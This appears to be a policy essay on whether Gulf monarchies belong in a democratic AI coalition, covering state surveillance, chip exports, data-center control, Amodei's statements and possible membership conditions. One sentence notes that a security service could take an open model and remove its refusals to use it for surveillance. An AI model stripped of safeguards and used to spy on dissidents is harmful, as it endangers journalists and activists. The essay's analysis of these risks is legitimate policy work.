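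He was later one of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents convicted in a mass trial. A court upheld those convictions in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026), which calls the convictions unfair and the sentences abusive.

The UAE also hired former American intelligence officers to hack the phones and computers of dissidents, journalists and foreign officials. Reuters revealed the program, Project Raven, in 2019. Three of the Americans later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution.

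The Saudi government recruited people inside an American company. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said a colleague, who fled to Saudi Arabia, had looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death over his posts on X and YouTube. Judges later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison.

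Qatar has a shorter public record. In 2021 it detained Malcolm Bidali, a Kenyan security guard who had blogged anonymously about the treatment of migrant workers. Someone had sent him a link that could have exposed his IP address, but researchers could not establish who sent it or whether it led to his arrest.

Advanced AI played no known part in any of these cases, most of which happened before ChatGPT existed. But Dubai's police already use simpler AI. They run a camera network with facial recognition and credited it with helping them arrest 319 suspects in 2018, whom they described as criminals. Nobody outside the Gulf security services knows whether they now use language models to read messages or pick targets. *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (Toukan, 2025) warns that they easily could, because the region's AI rules are mostly non-binding strategies and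 ethical guidelines.

Project Raven became public largely because one of its hackers, Lori Stroud, found that it was targeting Americans and eventually told Reuters. An AI system doing her job might also refuse, if its developer had trained it to, but a security service could choose an open model and remove the refusals.

### How much computing power surveillance needs

The third premise, that membership gives Gulf governments powerful AI, is weaker for surveillance, because using AI to read people's messages takes very little computing power and these governments may be able to do it without joining.

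Suppose a government wanted a language model to read 10,000 words a day from each of the UAE's 9.4 million residents. That is about 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per person, or 123 billion a day. A model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token needs about 60 billion operations to read one. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could read about 570 million tokens a day, so about 215 of them could read everything.

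A government could have bought that many chips under almost any rule Washington has considered. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single Emirati company import about eight times as many each year without a license. The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025 have more than 600 times the necessary capacity. Huawei chips running a Chinese open model would probably work too.

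Keeping the UAE out of the bloc would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance. Exclusion would matter more for phone hacking, because the best models are becoming valuable for it and their developers can still decide who uses them. Critics can also object to complicity. Democracies may have good reason not to supply the machines even if Emirati police will read everyone's messages without them.

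### Hosting chips without controlling them

Defenders of the Gulf projects often say that a country hosting American data centers does not control what happens inside them. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four projects and finds that this is true of only some.

Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings under an agreement with financial penalties and arbitration in London. American companies are expected to run the AI systems at Stargate UAE, though G42 owns the site. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon is to run the cloud services in its joint project with Humain, while Humain builds Saudi models there. But Humain is to own and operate the data centers it is filling with Nvidia chips, and Chavez found no public security agreement for them beyond ordinary export controls.

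*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. It concludes that Washington could use these operators to regulate chips that have already left the country.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. This is good evidence that an operator can refuse a government customer, but Microsoft acted only after The Guardian had reported on the surveillance. A journalist in Abu Dhabi would find it much harder to publish such a story.

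Hosting also gives a government some power even if it never touches the machines. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it can tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners. They add that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be up to 5 percent of that.

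Since July 2026, though, the hosting argument has not covered all the chips the UAE receives. BIS now lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced chips without a license. No American company has to operate these chips, so the third premise is true of them.

### What Amodei has said since his 2024 essay

Dario Amodei, whose 2024 essay popularized the entente strategy, has faced this problem both as a writer and as the head of a company that needs money.

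Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, as CNBC reported and The American Bazaar recalled. But on July 20, 2025, Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, he said the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He conceded that the deals would enrich "dictators". The Decoder reported that he thought a company could hardly run on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

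WIRED, which obtained the message, reported that he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. He wanted investors who would get a financial return but no control. He also admitted that the hope of further investment would give the funds some soft power over the company.

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the decision an "ethical reversal". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated it as a sign that companies with an ethical reputation were giving up their principles to pay for data centers. The charge is fair as a criticism of Anthropic's own record, but less so as a criticism of the entente strategy, which was for democracies to keep chips from their adversaries and did not cover whose money AI companies could take.

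Qatar's sovereign fund then joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in both of the company's rounds in the first half of 2026.

Between those rounds, in January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He thinks countries in the third group pose less danger because they do not develop frontier models, but he warns that they could seize a data center and use the AI running there for their own ends.

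In a footnote, he concedes that such sites might help democracies compete with China, especially if companies from democracies control them, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he recommends caution about putting very large ones in countries with weak institutions and weak rule of law. He does not give a size threshold or name the UAE.

Mowshowitz found it "curious" that AI companies came below these autocracies on the list. Amodei had acknowledged that ranking his own industry was awkward for him. Other critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and some pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants, according to The Decoder.

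Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave more detail on membership. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Members would share chips freely and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which include making autonomous weapons accountable to courts or other legitimate authorities, banning their domestic use, and stopping the government from buying citizens' data in bulk.

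This fills a gap in the 2024 essay, which asked countries to support the coalition's strategy but set no standard for how they treated their own people. The UAE could enact laws with the required wording, but a court order to switch off a drone is a weak safeguard where the rulers have final authority over the courts. The United States would not meet the standard today either, because American agencies can still buy the data that Amodei wants to keep from them.

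Under his terms, the standards apply to member states but not to investors, so Abu Dhabi could fail to qualify for membership and still own part of Anthropic.

### The comparison with China

The most common reply to the objection, also found in Amodei's ranking, is that China is far more dangerous than the Gulf monarchies. China has leading AI companies, a huge army and an elaborate surveillance state. The UAE has fewer people than Sweden and depends on the United States for its defense. If adding the UAE's electricity and money makes China less likely to get ahead, a supporter of democracy might reasonably accept an autocracy in the coalition.

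This argument is convincing about the risk of conquest. It doesn't address the risk to people who live in the Gulf, whose governments could use AI to make themselves impossible to remove, even if they threatened no one abroad. It also holds only if the Gulf makes a real difference to the AI race.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. Before the war, the UAE ranked first, mainly because a typical project there took about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. Finland, Canada and India came next. If the war delays projects by six months and adds moderate costs, returns in the UAE fall to 1.7 percent below the American level in the model. With a delay of a year and higher costs, they fall to 7.8 percent below, and the UAE drops to sixth.

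So the Gulf is a good but replaceable place to build. The Carnegie paper recommends working with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, partly because of their ties to China and their interest in using AI for "surveillance and social control". It notes that Norway's sovereign fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, so democracies have patient capital of their own. The comparison with China can justify some American-run data centers in Abu Dhabi, but it is much harder to see how giving the Emirati armed forces chips without a license helps to keep China behind.

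### Dictatorships in Cold War alliances

The United States has defended democracy alongside dictators before. Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949 under the dictator António Salazar, though the treaty's preamble commits its members to democracy and the rule of law. Washington wanted Portugal in the alliance because it needed air bases in the Azores. The United States also protected South Korea and Taiwan, which were dictatorships for most of the Cold War. A strict democratic test in 1955 would have excluded both, but they are now democracies with chip industries that no AI coalition could do without.

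The history of allies such as South Korea and Portugal supports patience, but it does not show that alliance made them democratic. South Koreans won direct presidential elections in 1987 through mass protests, after decades in which Washington had mostly backed their generals. Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974 because they were tired of fighting colonial wars. Rulers with powerful AI might detect such movements much earlier. If so, today's autocracies could be unable to follow South Korea's slow route to democracy.

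The United States also limited what it handed over. It stored nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey, including during periods of military rule, but kept the warheads in American custody. This is the best precedent for letting a country host a technology without controlling it, and it is stricter than the UAE's current terms, which allow G42 and the Emirati government to own their chips outright.

Iran turned out worse for Washington. The United States supplied the Shah with a research reactor, which started up in 1967, under Atoms for Peace, the program Amodei offers as a model for sharing AI. It later sold him F-14 fighters. The hostile government that came to power after the 1979 revolution kept both. The Gulf monarchies have proved much more stable than the Shah's, but they depend heavily on a few families, and if one of those families makes a bad choice, nobody can vote for an orderly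 change of course.

### Influence through engagement

Chavez makes a more hopeful case for including the Gulf states. He accepts that they are not democracies but thinks the partnerships could still spread democratic values if Washington builds transparency, accountability and limits on use into the data centers. An operator that keeps records of who uses its chips, for what, and under whose authority introduces a little accountability where there was none, and nobody would ask for those records if Chinese companies built the sites instead.

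Engagement has worked where Washington pushed. G42 broke with its Chinese partners because American officials and Microsoft made that a condition of cooperation. Washington did not push for political freedom, and there has been no comparable progress on it. Freedom House gave the UAE 18 points in both its 2024 and 2026 editions.

Toukan doubts that the pressure will come. She notes that the American deals include commercial security safeguards but little about responsible use, and that the Trump administration has cut support for democracy abroad. According to Democracy Without Borders, Freedom House found that EU governments have also turned away from aid programs that promote political rights.

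The Gulf states can also influence the United States. Chavez warns that American companies might keep quiet about human rights to protect their access to Gulf money and markets, and that foreign capital could steer American export decisions. He also expects Gulf governments to develop their own norms for using AI once their data centers are running, even if no technology leaks to China. His argument therefore supports engagement with firm conditions, several of which Washington has dropped since he wrote.

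### Is democracy the wrong test?

Some advocates of the Gulf partnerships reject the first premise. A Foreign Policy article summarized by the Middle East Institute calls democracy versus autocracy a "narrow lens". The UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology and invested in American infrastructure, and the article warns that China will quickly take America's place if Washington turns them away. Advocates could add that the UAE hosted American forces under Iranian fire in 2026, while several democracies have been reluctant even to restrict their exports to China.

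Judging states by their conduct has advantages. Officials can more easily check whether a company still uses Huawei equipment than measure a country's commitment to liberal values. The United States also avoids lecturing partners whose help it needs. And autocrats are not always less reliable than elected leaders. Emirati AI policy, for example, has changed less than American policy since January 2025.

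But this reply replaces the democratic argument instead of defending it. A bloc chosen for its loyalty to American technology may be good for the United States, and perhaps for its partners. But its members could not claim to Brazil or Indonesia that having accountable governments entitles them to control the world's most powerful technology. They would have to offer chips, money or protection, and China can offer at least two of these. The warning about a gap is also weaker for chips than for models, since Huawei cannot yet supply data centers on the scale the Gulf wants.

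### The democratic standing of the United States

Critics can use the first premise against the United States, the bloc's leader. It lost three points in Freedom House's 2026 report, the largest drop among the 88 countries rated Free, according to Human Rights Defenders blog's *Freedom House report* (2026). Its score of 81 is the lowest in ratings that go back to 1972 and equals South Africa's, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. Over 20 years the United States has lost 12 points, while the EU average fell by four.

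The United States now scores lower on democracy than any foreign Tier 1 destination did when BIS drew up the Diffusion Rule's list. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, warned in 2025 that the United States might soon stop qualifying as a democracy in the institute's data. Toukan argues that American decline encourages autocrats elsewhere by signaling that they have chosen the right path.

The United States still scores 63 points higher than the UAE, and Americans can sue their government, publish its secrets and vote against it. But the first premise depends on those safeguards working when a president wants to use AI against opponents, and its falling score is a reason to be less sure that they will. Amodei puts democracies second on his list of dangers partly because so few people are needed to operate AI tools. He also notes that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding.

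A bloc should not depend on the institutions of a single country. That conclusion is more useful than the usual one, that critics of the Gulf are hypocrites. If Washington alone decides who gets chips and models, people across the bloc, most of whom are not American, rely on American courts and voters to prevent abuse. Giving members a vote, as CNAS proposed in 2020, would provide a second check. It would also give the Gulf monarchies a vote if they were full members, so sharing power makes it harder to decide who should be a member.

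### Conditions short of full membership

Several proposals would give the Gulf states some benefits and withhold others. Chavez recommends basing access on the country's strategic alignment and the strength of its institutions, and on the project's size and intended use. Close allies with strong legal systems would get chips by default. Where local courts cannot support oversight, Washington would require direct contractual control, monitoring while the machines run and limited exposure to frontier models. The table compares four more specific conditions.

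| Condition | What it would help prevent | What it would leave open | How enforceable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment without hosting | Seizure and government use of local chips | Influence over AI companies | High |
| Running models but not training them | An independent Gulf frontier model | Surveillance and hacking with existing models | Moderate with an American operator, low without one |
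| A cap on the share of compute in any one country | Large-scale seizure and pressure on the bloc | Surveillance | High for American companies |
| Human rights conditions | Repression with the bloc's technology | Repression with other technology | Low, except for bans on named agencies |

Accepting Gulf investment without placing chips in the Gulf comes closest to answering the objection, because the chips stay in countries with independent courts. Amodei's 2025 position was close to this. Washington can already enforce such a policy. BIS can refuse export licenses, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, can keep an investor off a company's board or away from its technology. But the Gulf governments want chips at home and have tied their investment to getting them.

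A ban on training would keep a Gulf government from building its own frontier model, but the UAE's current terms contain no such ban. The same chips can train and run models, so an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which of the two a site is for. The distinction between training and running models is also becoming less clear, because developers now improve models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones. An American operator would still notice a large training run. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* leaves open where frontier training can safely take place and whether it needs new rules.

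Caps such as the Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit are easier to enforce, because American companies know where their chips are. A national limit would have to be fairly tight to have any effect in Abu Dhabi, since even the full campus may not exceed 5 percent of the world's AI capacity by 2030. A cap protects the bloc from the host, but it would do almost nothing to protect residents, because surveillance needs so few chips.

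Human rights conditions address the part of the objection that the other conditions miss. They are also the hardest to check, because Gulf governments imprison the people who would normally report violations. Freedom House judges that the UAE allows no freedom to organizations that do this work. An American operator's records could help check compliance at sites it runs, but not in a police data center.

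Bans on particular users are more practical. In October 2019 BIS put Chinese police agencies in Xinjiang and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime on its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs. BIS could similarly exclude Emirati police and state security agencies from license-free chips, and require G42 to refuse them as customers for surveillance work. The agencies could still buy a few hundred chips elsewhere, so the ban would mostly keep democracies from taking part in the surveillance.

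Even a well-written condition works only if the government is willing to apply it. Congress makes part of America's military aid to Egypt depend on human rights, but in September 2024 the Biden administration waived the conditions and approved the full $1.3 billion, citing Egypt's importance to American security. An official could make the same security argument for the UAE, with more reason after the war. The next practical opportunity to apply conditions is April 2027, when G42's license-free status expires.
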